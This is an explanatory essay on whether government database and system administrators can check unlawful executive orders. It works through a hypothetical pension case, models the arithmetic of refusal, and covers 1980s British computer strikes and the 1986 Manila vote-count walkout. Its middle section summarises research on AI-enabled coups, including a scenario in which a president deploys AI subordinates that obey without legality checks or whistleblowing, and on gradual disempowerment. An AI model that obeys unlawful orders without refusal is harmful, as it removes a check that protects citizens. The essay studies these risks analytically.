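# Government technologists and system administrators as a check on executive power

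## Who runs a government computer system

Governments now pay pensions, collect taxes and issue licences largely through software. A program works out what the state owes each person, applies the legal conditions and sends the payment. Software developers, database administrators, system administrators, security officers and outside contractors keep the program running, and few of them hold high office. They matter as a check on executive power because an official who gives an unlawful order needs other people to carry it out. In an agency full of clerks, the official needed the cooperation of a great many people, but in an automated agency it may take only one person who can type a command into a database.

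In a hypothetical case, Margaret Dunn, a retired nurse, draws a monthly pension from a national benefits agency. After she criticises the agency's director in the press, he tells his staff to stop her payments, though no law allows this.

### The order on paper

Suppose first that the agency keeps its records in filing cabinets. A registry clerk fetches Dunn's file. An examiner writes the decision and must record the grounds for it. A supervisor countersigns, a typist prepares the letter, a ledger clerk amends Dunn's card, and a clerk in the cheque section strikes her off the month's list. Six people have handled the case, and most of them know what a proper suspension looks like. Any of them might ask awkward questions, mislay the file for a fortnight or refuse.

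A refusal by one of the six rarely delays the order for long, because the supervisor can pass a reluctant clerk's work to someone else with the same training. Dunn's limited protection comes from the number of separate acts the order requires and the number of people who learn of it, rather than from any one person's courage. To stop ten thousand pensions, the director would need the same six steps ten thousand times over, and he could hardly keep that quiet.

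### The order in software

Now suppose the agency has automated. Dunn is a row in a database, with a field for her payment status. *LAF (Ledger Account File) Codes* (2023), a page from the staff manual of the Social Security Administration, which pays US old-age pensions, provides a model for that field. C means current payment, D means a benefit that will resume on a set date, S means one stopped indefinitely, and T means one that has ended. A second character usually gives the reason. S6 means an inadequate address, T1 means a death, and S9 means "miscellaneous suspension".

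Shortly before payday, a program finds every row with a C and writes a file of names and amounts for the system that moves the money, which in the United States the Treasury usually runs. Another program produces the letters. Nobody has to write them, because the Social Security Administration (2026) keeps stock paragraphs for suspensions, each with its own reason code and some with blanks for details such as the country where the recipient lives.

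Carrying out the director's order therefore only requires someone to replace a C with an S9. No one else then has to act on the case, because the program skips Dunn's row along with every other suspended one.

Permissions determine who can make the change. A user needs read permission to look at a record and write permission to alter it. A caseworker at the agency has limited write permission through the benefits application, where a form prompts for a reason and rejects impossible entries. The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, a handbook from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists three paths to a database: through the application, directly through the database, and through the operating system underneath it. Someone who edits the database directly bypasses the caseworker's form and its checks, and someone who controls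 the operating system controls the machine on which the database runs.

Accounts that open those two deeper paths give their holders privileged access, which is the ability to change a system, its data or other people's permissions in ways ordinary users cannot. A director doesn't need such an account if the caseworkers follow orders. The director needs the technical staff when the caseworkers refuse, or when the director would prefer that they not know.

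### Who could stop it

The developer works on source code, the text of the program, which contains general rules such as ending a pension when the recipient dies. The running program applies those rules to live data, the facts about particular people. A developer could add a rule that skips Dunn's pension number, but colleagues could read the number in the code. Agencies also normally write, test and run programs in separate environments, and GAO tells its auditors to look for evidence that managers verified and approved program changes. The developer can refuse to write the rule, which may delay the director by some days, but changing the program is a clumsy way to target one person. It suits a lasting order against a whole category of people, because a new rule also covers those who apply next year.

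The database administrator offers the shortest route to changing a single named person's record. *Knowledge of database administration principles and practices*, a page on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes this role as responsible for the systems that store, protect and answer queries on data. The page comes from the NICE Framework, a catalogue of cybersecurity work roles. In the invented agency, the administrator can change Dunn's C to an S9 with one line of text, and can make the same change to a million rows with a line hardly any longer.

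The administrator also has a procedural reason to refuse. According to GAO, changes to records made outside the application generally need the approval of the data owner, a senior official who answers for the data. An administrator who asks the director for that approval in writing is following the rules and slows the order down. This check is weaker if the database accepts the command without the approval, because the rule then binds only people who choose to follow it. It is also weaker if several administrators hold the same permission, because the director needs only one of them to comply.

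If all five refuse and the director brings in someone more willing, that person will need an account, which the system administrator creates. *An Introduction to Information Security*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists four main duties for the system administrator: installing and updating hardware and software, managing user accounts, overseeing backups, and putting technical security controls in place. Refusing to create an account has a broader effect than the database administrator's refusal, because it keeps out every replacement instead of blocking one command. The system administrator could also undo the damage by restoring Dunn's row from a backup, or do the damage personally through the operating system.

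Security specialists distrust that much power in one pair of hands, whoever the hands belong to. Their usual remedies are:

- least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the access its holder's duties require;
- separation of duties, which splits a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone;
- two-person control, a technical or procedural lock that opens only when two authorised people approve.

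These rules exist to catch thieves and careless staff. They would also hinder the director, unless he can order someone to switch them off.

The system security officer oversees the daily security of the system and checks that staff comply with policy. In the invented agency, this officer cannot edit Dunn's record but can read the logs, which automatically record which account changed a row, when, and what the old and new values were. GAO advises agencies not to let the people who administer access also administer the audit functions, because someone who controls both can make a change and then hide it. A log doesn't prevent a change that stops Dunn's payment, but it preserves proof of the change, which the security officer is well placed to find and report.

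The chief information officer ranks above these staff, sets security policy, oversees the people with security duties and makes sure that the agency's systems have formal authorisation to operate. The officer probably never types a command, but has power over the people who do, and can back the database administrators in their refusal or tell the system administrator to open the account. A separate authorising official accepts the risk of running each system and decides whether a significant change calls for a fresh authorisation. Altering one row is not a significant change, and shutting the system down to protect Dunn would stop everyone else's pension as well.

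NIST's account of these roles also shows a weakness in objections based on security. NIST says management is "ultimately responsible for determining the level of acceptable risk". If a system administrator objects that a new account is risky, a superior with the proper authority can accept the risk, which settles the objection. An objection that the order is illegal can't be settled this way, because no manager has the authority to accept illegality.

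The last group is contractors, since the agency may not own the computers. NIST notes that cloud companies may take over managing how an agency's information is stored, processed and transmitted, though the agency remains responsible for ensuring that they protect it properly. The contractor's engineers may control the layers beneath the database even if they have never heard of Margaret Dunn. The company could refuse to give the director's new man access, or it could supply the willing engineer the agency lacks. The director might find the company easier to persuade than a civil servant because it has a contract to renew.

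An automated agency may employ as many people as a paper office, but fewer of them must act to carry out an order. The director needed six people to act in turn on paper, whereas in software he needs only one person with write permission, provided the others don't interfere. A second approval enforced by the software would partly restore the old arrangement, because the director would then need two people, and either could hold up the order by refusing if nobody else could approve in that person's place.

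### Digital-service staff, USDS and DOGE

Not every government technologist holds credentials of this kind. Since the 2010s several governments have set up digital services, small central teams that redesign public websites and advise agencies on software. The US Digital Service (USDS) began in 2014 inside the White House budget office. *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency* (Goldman, 2025) describes how USDS hired engineers, designers and product managers, mostly from private companies, for tours of about two years in small teams at agencies such as Social Security and Veterans Affairs. A designer on such a team may know a benefits system well but have no power to change its records. If she refuses to cooperate, the agency loses advice and future improvements, whereas a database administrator who refuses leaves a specific command unentered. This difference matters whenever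 someone claims that "government technologists" could stop something, although an engineer on a digital-service team may receive an account for the length of a project.

The main American test of these questions also began at USDS. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). It renamed USDS the US DOGE Service, moved it out of the budget office, and created within it a temporary organisation to pursue an 18-month programme called the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE. The businessman Elon Musk was DOGE's public face. The order required each agency to have a DOGE team of at least four employees, typically a lead, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. It also required agency heads to give USDS "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and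 computer systems, to the maximum extent consistent with law.

That order uses the word "access" for everything from reading one table to rewriting it. The ambiguity remained when auditors examined four agencies for GAO's *DOGE* (September 2026). The agencies' DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems between them, but the auditors could not determine the extent or level of that access from what the agencies provided.

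The temporary organisation ended on 4 July 2026, as the order required. It is less clear whether DOGE itself ended. The federal personnel chief, Scott Kupor, had said in November 2025 that it was no longer a "centralized entity" (Fortune, 2025). But the order did not abolish USDS, and GAO's *DOGE* (August 2026), a separate study of DOGE's personnel, raises the possibility that USDS and agency staff will carry on some of the work. In April 2026 a USDS official said the unit was adding staff, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures*. In July The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026) described DOGE personnel as still embedded in the government.

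### Exit, blocking and reporting

Technical staff who object to an order can refuse in three ways. Exit means resigning, as 21 USDS staff did in February 2025. Blocking means staying in the job but declining to act, as when a database administrator does not type the command. Reporting means disclosing the misconduct to someone who may be able to act on it, such as an inspector general, a legislator, a court or a journalist.

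In Dunn's case, resigning, blocking and reporting have different effects. If the database administrator resigns, the director loses her skill but no longer faces her resistance, and her permission can pass to a successor. If she blocks, the pension continues until the director finds a way round her or dismisses her. If she reports, the pension may still stop, but Dunn gains a chance of getting it back. An administrator can also combine the three, and people who block often end up resigning or reporting. Blocking covers only inaction, so an administrator who locked all her colleagues out of the database to protect Dunn would be going much further, by seizing control of the system.

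A pivotal insider is a person inside an organisation whose refusal would stop or seriously delay an order. Automation may turn the people who run government systems into pivotal insiders, because very few of them can make the change and the director almost certainly cannot make it himself. But he needs only one of them. He depends on a reluctant administrator only until he finds someone else who has the permission, or gives it to a newcomer who can learn enough about the system to stop Dunn's pension without stopping everyone else's.

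## Theories of who matters when execution is automated

The director's reliance on one willing technician is an extreme case of a change that public administration scholars had noticed by the early 2000s. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) studied what they called decision factories, large agencies that apply the law to thousands of similar cases. They argued that computers were moving these agencies through three stages and, in the process, shifting power over outcomes from one group of staff to another.

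### From the clerk's window to the system

In a street-level bureaucracy, the officials who deal with citizens in person decide their cases with a good deal of discretion. The term comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued that such officials in effect make policy, because their habits and shortcuts determine what people receive. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still process cases, but a computer fixes the questions, applies the rules and proposes the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, software makes most individual decisions, and its designers hold the discretion that clerks once had. An official looks at a case only if the citizen complains or appeals.

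Dutch student grants went through the whole sequence. Officials at the State Student Grants Department once decided who was gifted and poor enough to deserve help, and they often knew the applicants. Their decisions could be arbitrary. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step required standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the official did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the old allocating officers. From about 1996 the form processors began to disappear because students could enter their own data.

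The handling of traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a speeding Dutch driver met a police officer who might settle for a warning, then perhaps a prosecutor who could lower the fine or drop the case, and as a last resort a judge. That year the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and set up a central collection agency, the CJIB, with a large new computer system. A camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and the CJIB's computers generated the fine. A prosecutor saw the case only if the driver appealed. Even a driver who could prove that the traffic sign had been missing could no longer get a reduction.

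Bovens and Zouridis thought much of this was good for the rule of law, since automated decisions don't depend on whether an official sees an applicant arrive by car. But they worried about the people who write the software, who have to decide what vague legal terms mean in code, which definitions to use and which databases to link. Those choices affect every case. The designers of the student-grant system, for example, translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. On this view, system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts are the new street-level bureaucrats, and parliament ought to check their work as it checks legislation.

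Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large, centralised agencies that apply laws with an if/then form, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Margaret Dunn's pensions agency is well within those limits.

### What designers can refuse

Eighteen years later the two returned to the subject with Marlies van Eck, a legal scholar who had studied two more Dutch systems. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report that a computer decided 77% of child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million income-tax returns filed each year. The tax authority's figure for a person's income also goes into a national database, which other agencies use to calculate means-tested benefits. In the systems van Eck studied, staff could not delete a retracted decision once it had become a code in the data. They could only add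 a note that it was wrong. In a system like that, Dunn's S9 could keep causing trouble in other agencies' files after a court had restored her pension.

The 2020 chapter attributes more influence to technologists than the original article did. At the CJIB, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and were free to devise their own improvements. They had no formal authority, but in practice they steered much of the software's development. Data analysts, who search the agency's records for patterns such as signs of fraud, also had wide latitude. According to the chapter, however, a minister or senior manager must still approve each new application or link before it goes into use. Developers therefore have plenty of influence over policy through what they propose and how they carry out what others have adopted, but no obvious way to veto an unlawful order.

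Other researchers doubt that "the designer" is one kind of person. For *Responsible AI and Power*, Peters, Smit and Versendaal interviewed 22 people involved with a Dutch digital platform for planning permits and asked what the role of system engineer is in practice. Legal knowledge engineers, planning experts, business-rule specialists, programme managers, associations of cities, consultants and suppliers' developers all had some influence on the platform's design. The interviews only partly confirmed that power was shifting to the system level. Policy staff tended to think the software would take over the whole decision, while technical staff thought it would digitise the procedure and leave the weighing of interests to people. Some power did shift unintentionally, because small cities short of money and expertise copied central government's templates, which let the template designers standardise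 those cities' decisions.

In *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology*, a master's thesis that systematically reviews this literature, Luo (2024) argues against equating technical staff with system-level bureaucrats, since their role varies with the organisation, and finds the shift to system-level bureaucracy still largely theoretical. Calling the shift theoretical seems too strong for Dutch taxes and child benefits, where, by van Eck's figures, computers make most of the decisions. The criticism is fairer when applied to the second half of the theory, that the designers inherited the clerks' power.

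Many technical staff may simply build what they are told to build. *Public Sector Open Source Software Projects* (2023) assumes, but does not show, that commissioned developers, mostly contractors, have little power beyond giving technical advice. A practitioner interviewed in Statecraft's *how to actually implement a policy* says that US government officials similarly treat requirements as fixed and expect technologists to "just implement them". Good people inside the system had suggested launching a website to a few users first, but those in charge still believed that everything had to launch at once.

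However, a person with very little say over policy may still be able to stop an order. The database administrator who can change Dunn's row may never have influenced a rule. Bovens and Zouridis include system managers among the staff who remain in a system-level bureaucracy, but their theory is about discretion, and privileged access is a different source of power. The theory explains why the clerks are no longer there to refuse, but not whether anyone else's refusal would have any effect.

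### Rulers who need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, leak or stall, which limits what a ruler can do even where the law does not. According to the report, published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI, a ruler who could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person would escape that limit.

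In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president deploys AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize presidential directives, with minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let the plan proceed, and the president ends up with AI subordinates that neither refuse orders nor blow the whistle. According to the report, AI systems probably wouldn't be this obedient by default, and developers would probably face pressure to make them follow the law. But the report also notes that leaders have both the authority and the incentive to push the other way, and that it is hard to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal.

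*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a deliberate plot. It compares a state run by AI to a rentier state, which lives on oil or other resource income and can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. A government that no longer needed people to staff its offices might likewise have less reason to listen to them.

Officials' ability to refuse orders was a real check that AI might remove, though probably a weaker one than the number of employees would suggest. Forethought cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973 as an example of this check. President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and the attorney general and his deputy both refused and resigned, but the third official in line dismissed the prosecutor the same evening. Ordinary bureaucracies also train people not to refuse.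 *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats officials as moral agents with convictions of their own, but describes how their organisations reward professional conduct and discourage them from acting on those convictions.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that rulers can lose control without anyone seizing the state. Control gradually passes to whatever drafts the documents and decides which reports reach the top, until the ruler can no longer govern independently of it. The paper's example is an automated system that raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to disprove its figures. Ministers were insulated from the damage until a Royal Commission examined it. The case is good evidence that automation can muffle complaints that would have overwhelmed a paper office, but weaker evidence that ministers had lost control, since they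 could have learned more about the scheme and ended it if they had wanted to.

Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that the risks they describe depend on AI far more capable than anything then available. Stopping a pension does not require such AI, because ordinary payment software has already replaced most of the people who once handled pensions. AI has yet to replace the few who understand the system and hold its login accounts, but in 2020 Zouridis and colleagues expected computers to replace software engineers and data analysts too.

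### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose five people at the agency each have an account that can change Dunn's record. Each would refuse the director's order with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The 0.5 is chosen for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate.

If any one of them can make the change alone, the order fails only when all five refuse. The chance of that is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. On average, the director would have to ask fewer than two people before finding a willing one. For Dunn to have even odds of keeping her pension, each administrator would need about an 87% chance of refusing.

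If the software needs approval from any two of the five to accept the change, the order fails only when nobody agrees or exactly one person does. The first can happen in one way out of 32 and the second in five, so the order fails about 19% of the time. If two named people must both approve, the order has a one in four chance of succeeding and fails 75% of the time.

Dunn is therefore much safer with two people who can't replace each other than with five who can. Bovens and Zouridis were right that few people remain in the process, but being one of them gives a person no power if a colleague can do the same thing.

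The same reasoning explains what Forethought's argument gets right about large numbers. If the director wants to stop 10,000 pensions through a paper office with 100 examiners and half of them refuse, the other half can still do the work, but it takes twice as long, and 50 people who object to the order know about it. Needing many examiners restrains the director through delay and exposure, even though no single examiner is pivotal. A database that lets one command stop all 10,000 pensions removes that restraint even without AI.

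Real colleagues don't decide independently, because they read the same legal advice and fear the same boss. Suppose there is an even chance that the order looks plainly unlawful to everybody. If it does, each person refuses with probability 0.9, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.1. Each administrator still refuses half the time overall, but the results for the group change considerably, as the middle column of the table shows. In the last column, decisions are independent again, but the director can add one account holder who is certain to comply.

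| Who must approve | Order fails, independent refusals | Order fails, correlated refusals | Order fails, one loyal newcomer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 3% | 30% | 0% |
| Any two of five | 19% | 46% | 3% |
| Two named people | 75% | 59% | 75%, or 50% if the newcomer takes a named place |

Correlation helps Dunn when the director needs only one willing person, because it makes a unanimous refusal far more likely, but it hurts her slightly when two named people must both approve. One refusal is then enough to block an order, and correlated refusals tend to fall on the same orders. If all five people always decided alike, the order would fail half the time under every rule. Copies of a single AI model may decide almost alike, since whatever leads one copy to refuse an order will usually lead the others to refuse it too.

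Decisions to comply or refuse can also be correlated because each person acts on what they expect colleagues to do. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson summarises the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. A plotter therefore tries to make success look settled, for instance by seizing a radio station, or by telling a room of commanders that they have all agreed and counting on none of them to object. Singh writes about armies, but a database administrator faces a similar problem. If she refuses alone, she may lose her job without protecting anyone, because a colleague can carry out the order instead. She has more reason to refuse if she knows her colleagues will too, which gives a director who wants the order carried out a strong reason to tell her that they have already agreed to it.

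Davidson adds that a plotter who commanded a loyal tenth of the forces could succeed if the other nine-tenths did nothing. The same is true of a rule that lets any one of five people carry out an order, since if one is willing, the other four can't stop it by doing nothing.

Adding a loyal newcomer weakens the check more than any reluctant administrator can make up for. Once the newcomer is on the list, a rule that needs one approval offers no protection, and under a rule that needs any two, the chance of blocking the director falls back to 3%. The rule that requires approval from two named people works only as long as the director cannot change the names. The person who controls the list of account holders therefore matters more to the director than anyone on it. Even if the system administrator refuses to create the newcomer's account, the director can still go back to the original five.

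### When an insider is pivotal

An administrator is a pivotal insider only if they have exclusive access and scarce knowledge, would be slow to replace, and are willing to refuse. Failing to meet one of these conditions can make the others useless.

An administrator has exclusive access when nobody else can carry out the order without her, for example because she holds the only account or is one of two people whose approval the software requires. Her access is not exclusive if the director can get round her through a contractor, a backup account or a superior who can grant new permissions.

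Knowledge matters because access to a system is of limited use to someone who doesn't understand it. Bialski (2025), in *Computer says 'no'*, argues from two ethnographic examples that bugs and old code help software developers negotiate their tasks and assert power towards management. The two Dutch systems that van Eck studied had grown over so many years that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. People who have worked on such a system for decades have tacit knowledge of it, meaning knowledge that is not written down. How much protection this offers depends on what they are ordered to do, and it is weakest against the simplest abuses. Removing a whole category of pensioners without disrupting everyone else's payments might take months of study, but changing Dunn's C to an S9 takes almost no knowledge.

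Whether replacing an administrator is slow or fast depends on what else might happen in the meantime. If the director needs two weeks to bring in someone competent, and Dunn's lawyer can get before a judge in one, the administrator's refusal may save the pension even though she loses her job. If nobody outside the agency knows about the order, the same delay achieves very little. This is one reason blocking and reporting work better together.

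Willingness is the hardest condition to infer from an organisation chart. *Understanding data professionals in the police* (Fest, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) found that data professionals in the Dutch police exercised discretion and knew which public values were at stake, but often did not turn that awareness into responsible practice. Schäfer's *Data professionals within the Dutch national police and their data practices* reports that they used various arguments to distance themselves from their responsibilities or play them down. The study concerns everyday work with data, and people may behave differently when an order is flagrantly illegal, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who sees the problem will refuse to take part.

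Theory can identify the conditions under which administrators could check executive power, but it cannot establish how often real administrators refuse or how many agencies have one they could not replace in time. The 3% and 75% figures follow from an assumed willingness to refuse.

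## Strikes and walkouts by government computer staff in the 1980s

British civil servants at tax and benefit computer centres went on strike over pay in 1981 and over shift work in 1984. In the Philippines, technicians counting votes walked out in 1986 because they believed the figures were false. The British strikers were not resisting an unlawful order, so their disputes are poor evidence about whether staff will act on conscience. The strikes are more useful for judging how long a government can manage without its computer staff and how much it will spend to do so, which an administrator might want to know before refusing an order.

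### Tax collection in 1981

The 1981 dispute began after the government suspended the system that had set civil servants' pay by comparison with other employers, and offered them a 7% rise. About 273,000 staff joined a one-day strike on 9 March. The unions then called out small groups of key staff, mainly at sites that handled government money or ran its computers. These included the income tax centres at Cumbernauld and Shipley, and the value added tax (VAT) centre at Southend. According to Hansard (1981), the official record of the British Parliament, an average of some 3,900 staff were on selective strike each day, out of more than half a million civil servants.

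Colleagues who stayed at work helped pay for the strike. The unions gave selective strikers 85% of their normal salary, untaxed, so nearly all of them took home more than usual, according to a confidential Cabinet Office review of February 1982 in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *The 1981 Civil Service Dispute*. Processed World (1981), an activist magazine, reported that each working colleague paid a levy of about $2.10 a week. The dispute lasted 22 weeks and cost the unions and their members about £24 million.

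The strike at Southend completely stopped VAT repayments, which the computer centre there handled for businesses that had paid more VAT on their purchases than they collected on their sales. Peter Rees, a Treasury minister, told Parliament in April that about 10,000 claims arrived every day in random order. That was too many to pay by hand, even selectively, and his officials had no valid way to pick out the firms in hardship. Hansard records no date for resuming repayments other than the end of the strike. The operators had nearly complete leverage over repayments, but traders bore much of the cost, while the Treasury held on to money it owed them.

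Tax collection was easier to maintain, because a large company could pay with a single cheque. A small number of middle and senior managers banked the large cheques, which came to £4.35 billion of Inland Revenue money and £1.7 billion of Customs money. They did not bank the far more numerous small cheques or update the records. Processed World reported that computer workers at commercial banks were refusing to handle the cheques, but the sums banked suggest that such refusals had a limited effect. By 2 July, according to Hansard, the Exchequer had received over three-quarters of the net revenue due since the strike began. According to another Hansard answer, £4 billion to £4.5 billion was still delayed.

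An MP asked the chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, whether he would hire qualified computer operators from outside the unions. Howe replied, according to Hansard, that specialist operators were only a small proportion of the staff the centres needed. He said that hiring clerical specialists on the scale required, without directly relevant experience, would not necessarily improve matters, and that the existing workaround was already bringing in much of the money. Howe was describing the difficulty of replacing a whole team at once. He might have found a single operator much easier to replace, so an administrator who refuses alone may have less leverage.

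Much of the government's extra interest cost came too late to help the strikers. The government had to borrow while it waited for the tax, and in early July it expected to pay £140 million in extra interest by the end of that month, according to Hansard. But the backlog outlasted the strike, and Howe's monthly figures in Hansard rise from £15 million in April to £50 million in July, then to between £60 million and £70 million a month from August to November. By the end of January 1982 the total was £450 million to £500 million, according to Hansard (1982). Dividing £500 million by the average of 3,900 strikers gives nearly £130,000 per striker.

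The unions won only half a percentage point more than the original 7% offer, and access to arbitration the following year. The government wanted to hold down pay across the public sector and was prepared to bear a large cost to do so. It also faced little public pressure, since most people barely noticed the strike. The unions had chosen not to close local social security offices. Some people believed ministers raised their offer only when the action began to affect local unemployment benefit offices.

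The Cabinet Office officials were most worried about the loyalty of middle managers. They estimated that without the few who banked the cheques, £12 billion of revenue would have been outstanding instead of £6 billion, and the interest would have doubled to £1 billion. Those managers came closer to being pivotal insiders than most of the strikers did, because the government depended on them to get round the strike. In some local offices, managers obstructed the government by refusing to start the procedure for sending home, without pay, staff who would not work normally. Regional managers had to take over the procedure and found it difficult to carry out.

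### The Newcastle benefits computer in 1984

The next big stoppage hit payments to the public. The Department of Health and Social Security ran pensions from a computer centre in Newcastle and child benefit from a linked centre at nearby Washington. Management wanted to reorganise the operators' shifts, expecting to save about £700,000 a year. Ministers said in Hansard (1984) that under their offer no existing shift worker would lose pay before April 1986. The unions broke off talks and went on strike on 14 May 1984. In July, Hansard recorded 408 staff on strike at Newcastle.

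The department kept most pensions and child benefit flowing by reusing what the computer had already produced. Many people drew their money with an order book, a book of vouchers that they cashed at a post office. When a book ran out, the Post Office simply went on paying against its stub. The arrangements in Hansard and an earlier answer in Hansard differed according to how a person was normally paid:

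| Normal method | Method during the strike | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Order book | Post Office paid on the stubs of expired books | The stub showed an old award |
| Bank or building society credit | Automatic credits continued | Pension credits could not reflect changes in circumstances |
| Payable order, in Britain | Local benefit offices paid on application | Pensioners had to contact the office |
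| Payable order, overseas | Staff prepared orders by hand | Pensioners had to contact the overseas branch |

The annual benefit increase in November was harder to manage because the old books showed the old rates. The department prepared covers showing the new rates for Post Office staff to attach to the expired books. In a minute to Number 10, *The computer strike at DHSS Newcastle*, David Willetts, then an adviser to the prime minister, predicted that the strikers would realise they faced a long struggle once they found they could not stop the increase.

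The emergency system was much better at repeating a payment than at working out a new one. By 10 July the department had made nearly 30,000 refunds to people who had overpaid national insurance, compared with about 42,000 by the same point a year earlier, and it expected the delays to get worse. The department also paid some people too much. Ministers later said in Hansard (1985) that they would not generally press for repayment if the claimant could not reasonably have prevented or noticed the mistake.

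The department filled 3,000 additional posts to deal with the dispute, according to Hansard, or about seven for every striker counted in July. The government's figure for the net cost in 1984–85, also in Hansard, was £145 million. It paid the Post Office £110 million to run the emergency payments, and spent £34 million on extra staff and overtime and £5 million on publicity, postage and similar items. It saved £4 million on the strikers' salaries and on posting order books from Newcastle. Willcocks and Mason (1987), in *Computerising*, put the cost at more than £150 million and blamed managers for planning the new technology without understanding how it would affect staff.

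Keeping the payments going without the 408 strikers cost £145 million, or about £355,000 per striker. That was more than 35 times what their absence saved in salaries and postage, which came to less than £10,000 per striker. It was also equal to about 200 years of the savings management expected from the new shifts. The per-striker figure is rough, because 408 is a count from one month and may leave out the operators at Washington, who were also on strike. If it does, the true figure is lower.

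Ministers considered replacing the strikers. In October an MP urged the government to dismiss them and recruit from a "large national pool of skilled operators". The minister, Tony Newton, replied, according to Hansard, that this would be inappropriate during negotiations. His colleague Rhodes Boyson had already written to the chancellor, in *The DHSS Newcastle shiftworking dispute*, about a plan to recruit new staff if the strikers rejected the latest offer. Barney Hayhoe, a Treasury minister, warned in *DHSS Newcastle shiftworking dispute* that taking on casual staff might give militants a chance to extend the action. If Hayhoe was right, the risk that other staff would join the strike helped protect the operators from being replaced.

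The conciliation service ACAS was hosting talks on the dispute by late July. In November the government made an offer under which, it said, nobody need lose take-home pay. Two of the three unions accepted and agreed to return to work on 28 November, but striking members of the third, the Civil and Public Services Association, rejected it against the advice of their own national officials, according to Hansard. They were still on strike in mid-December. *DHSS shiftworkers' dispute at Newcastle Central Office and Washington Child Benefit Centre* (1985), a pamphlet in the Working Class Movement Library, gives the end date as 22 January 1985, 36 weeks after the start. According to Hansard, some emergency payments continued into March, and in July the pensions office was still taking up to four weeks to deal with letters.

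The November offer was better for the strikers than the promise of protection until April 1986, so the strike probably won them something. But the government had spent £145 million in a dispute over shifts. A director determined to enforce an unlawful order might be just as willing to spend public money to get round staff who refused.

### When a manual fallback works

After another pay dispute disrupted the VAT computer in 1987, the Treasury asked departments how they would cope with the next one. Their answers, reported in *Government Computer Systems* (Mueller 1988), a paper by a senior Treasury official, show that computer staff's leverage varied widely between departments. The tax authorities could still bank the largest payments by hand. The Department of Employment could pay the unemployed with cheques produced by hand, which had worked well in 1987. The Department of Energy had only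 about 30 computer specialists among roughly 1,000 staff, and thought it could get by without them for a month or two.

The office that paid public service pensions was in a weaker position. It had so many pensioners and so few staff that a full manual system was "impracticable". It planned to rerun the previous bank payment tapes, ask the Post Office to honour expired books, and make as many other payments by hand as it could. That might have worked tolerably for people whose pensions had not changed, but new pensioners had no earlier payment to repeat. The agriculture department, which paid subsidies to farmers and food exporters, expected serious difficulties after two weeks.

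A fallback of this kind would have helped Dunn. If the director had ordered her pension stopped during the Newcastle strike, when the computer system wasn't working, the Post Office would have kept paying against her old book unless someone separately told it to stop. But the same strike would have caused errors and delays for many other pensioners.

The Treasury paper also proposed ways to weaken the staff's position. Departments could spread work across several sites or give some of it to outside firms. The paper also recommended that, as far as practicable, they keep people with a known history of industrial action out of key computer posts and move those already there to less sensitive work. It conceded that a shortage of computer staff made this "more easily said than done". Choosing staff this way is close to what the director would do by adding a loyal newcomer to the list of account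 holders, except that the Treasury recommended it as ordinary prudence.

These fallbacks may no longer exist. An agency that has closed its paper channels may have no order books that post offices can honour and too few local staff to make payments by hand. Its technical staff might then be able to cause far more disruption than the Newcastle operators did, and far more harm to pensioners. But the Newcastle computers needed operators working in shifts, whereas an automated system may keep making payments on schedule for weeks after the staff have left. If someone had already changed Dunn's code to S9, she would stay unpaid during a walkout while everyone else was paid as usual.

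### The Manila vote count in 1986

On 7 February 1986 Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines, stood against Corazon Aquino in a snap election. The official Commission on Elections, known as Comelec, showed its running count on a public tally board in a Manila convention hall, while technicians tabulated the votes by computer. Two days after the vote, some of the technicians noticed that the board did not match their printouts. NZPA-Reuter's *Counters claim proof of fraud*, a news agency report from that week, gives their figures:

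| | Printouts | Tally board | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcos | 2,720,019 | 3,056,236 | 336,217 |
| Aquino | 2,766,324 | 2,903,348 | 137,024 |
| Leader | Aquino by 46,305 | Marcos by 152,888 | |

The technicians said all the extra votes came from two northern regions where Marcos was strong. They walked out with what they said was evidence of the padding. The news report describes about 30 women leaving in tears, while Rappler (2013) lists 35 people by name. Colonel Pedro Baraoidan, who headed the National Computer Centre and was helping Comelec with the count, called them "hardcore" opposition sympathisers. The technicians denied this and said they had left for "a basic professional reason". They spent the next 11 days hiding in a military camp, a religious house and a retreat house.

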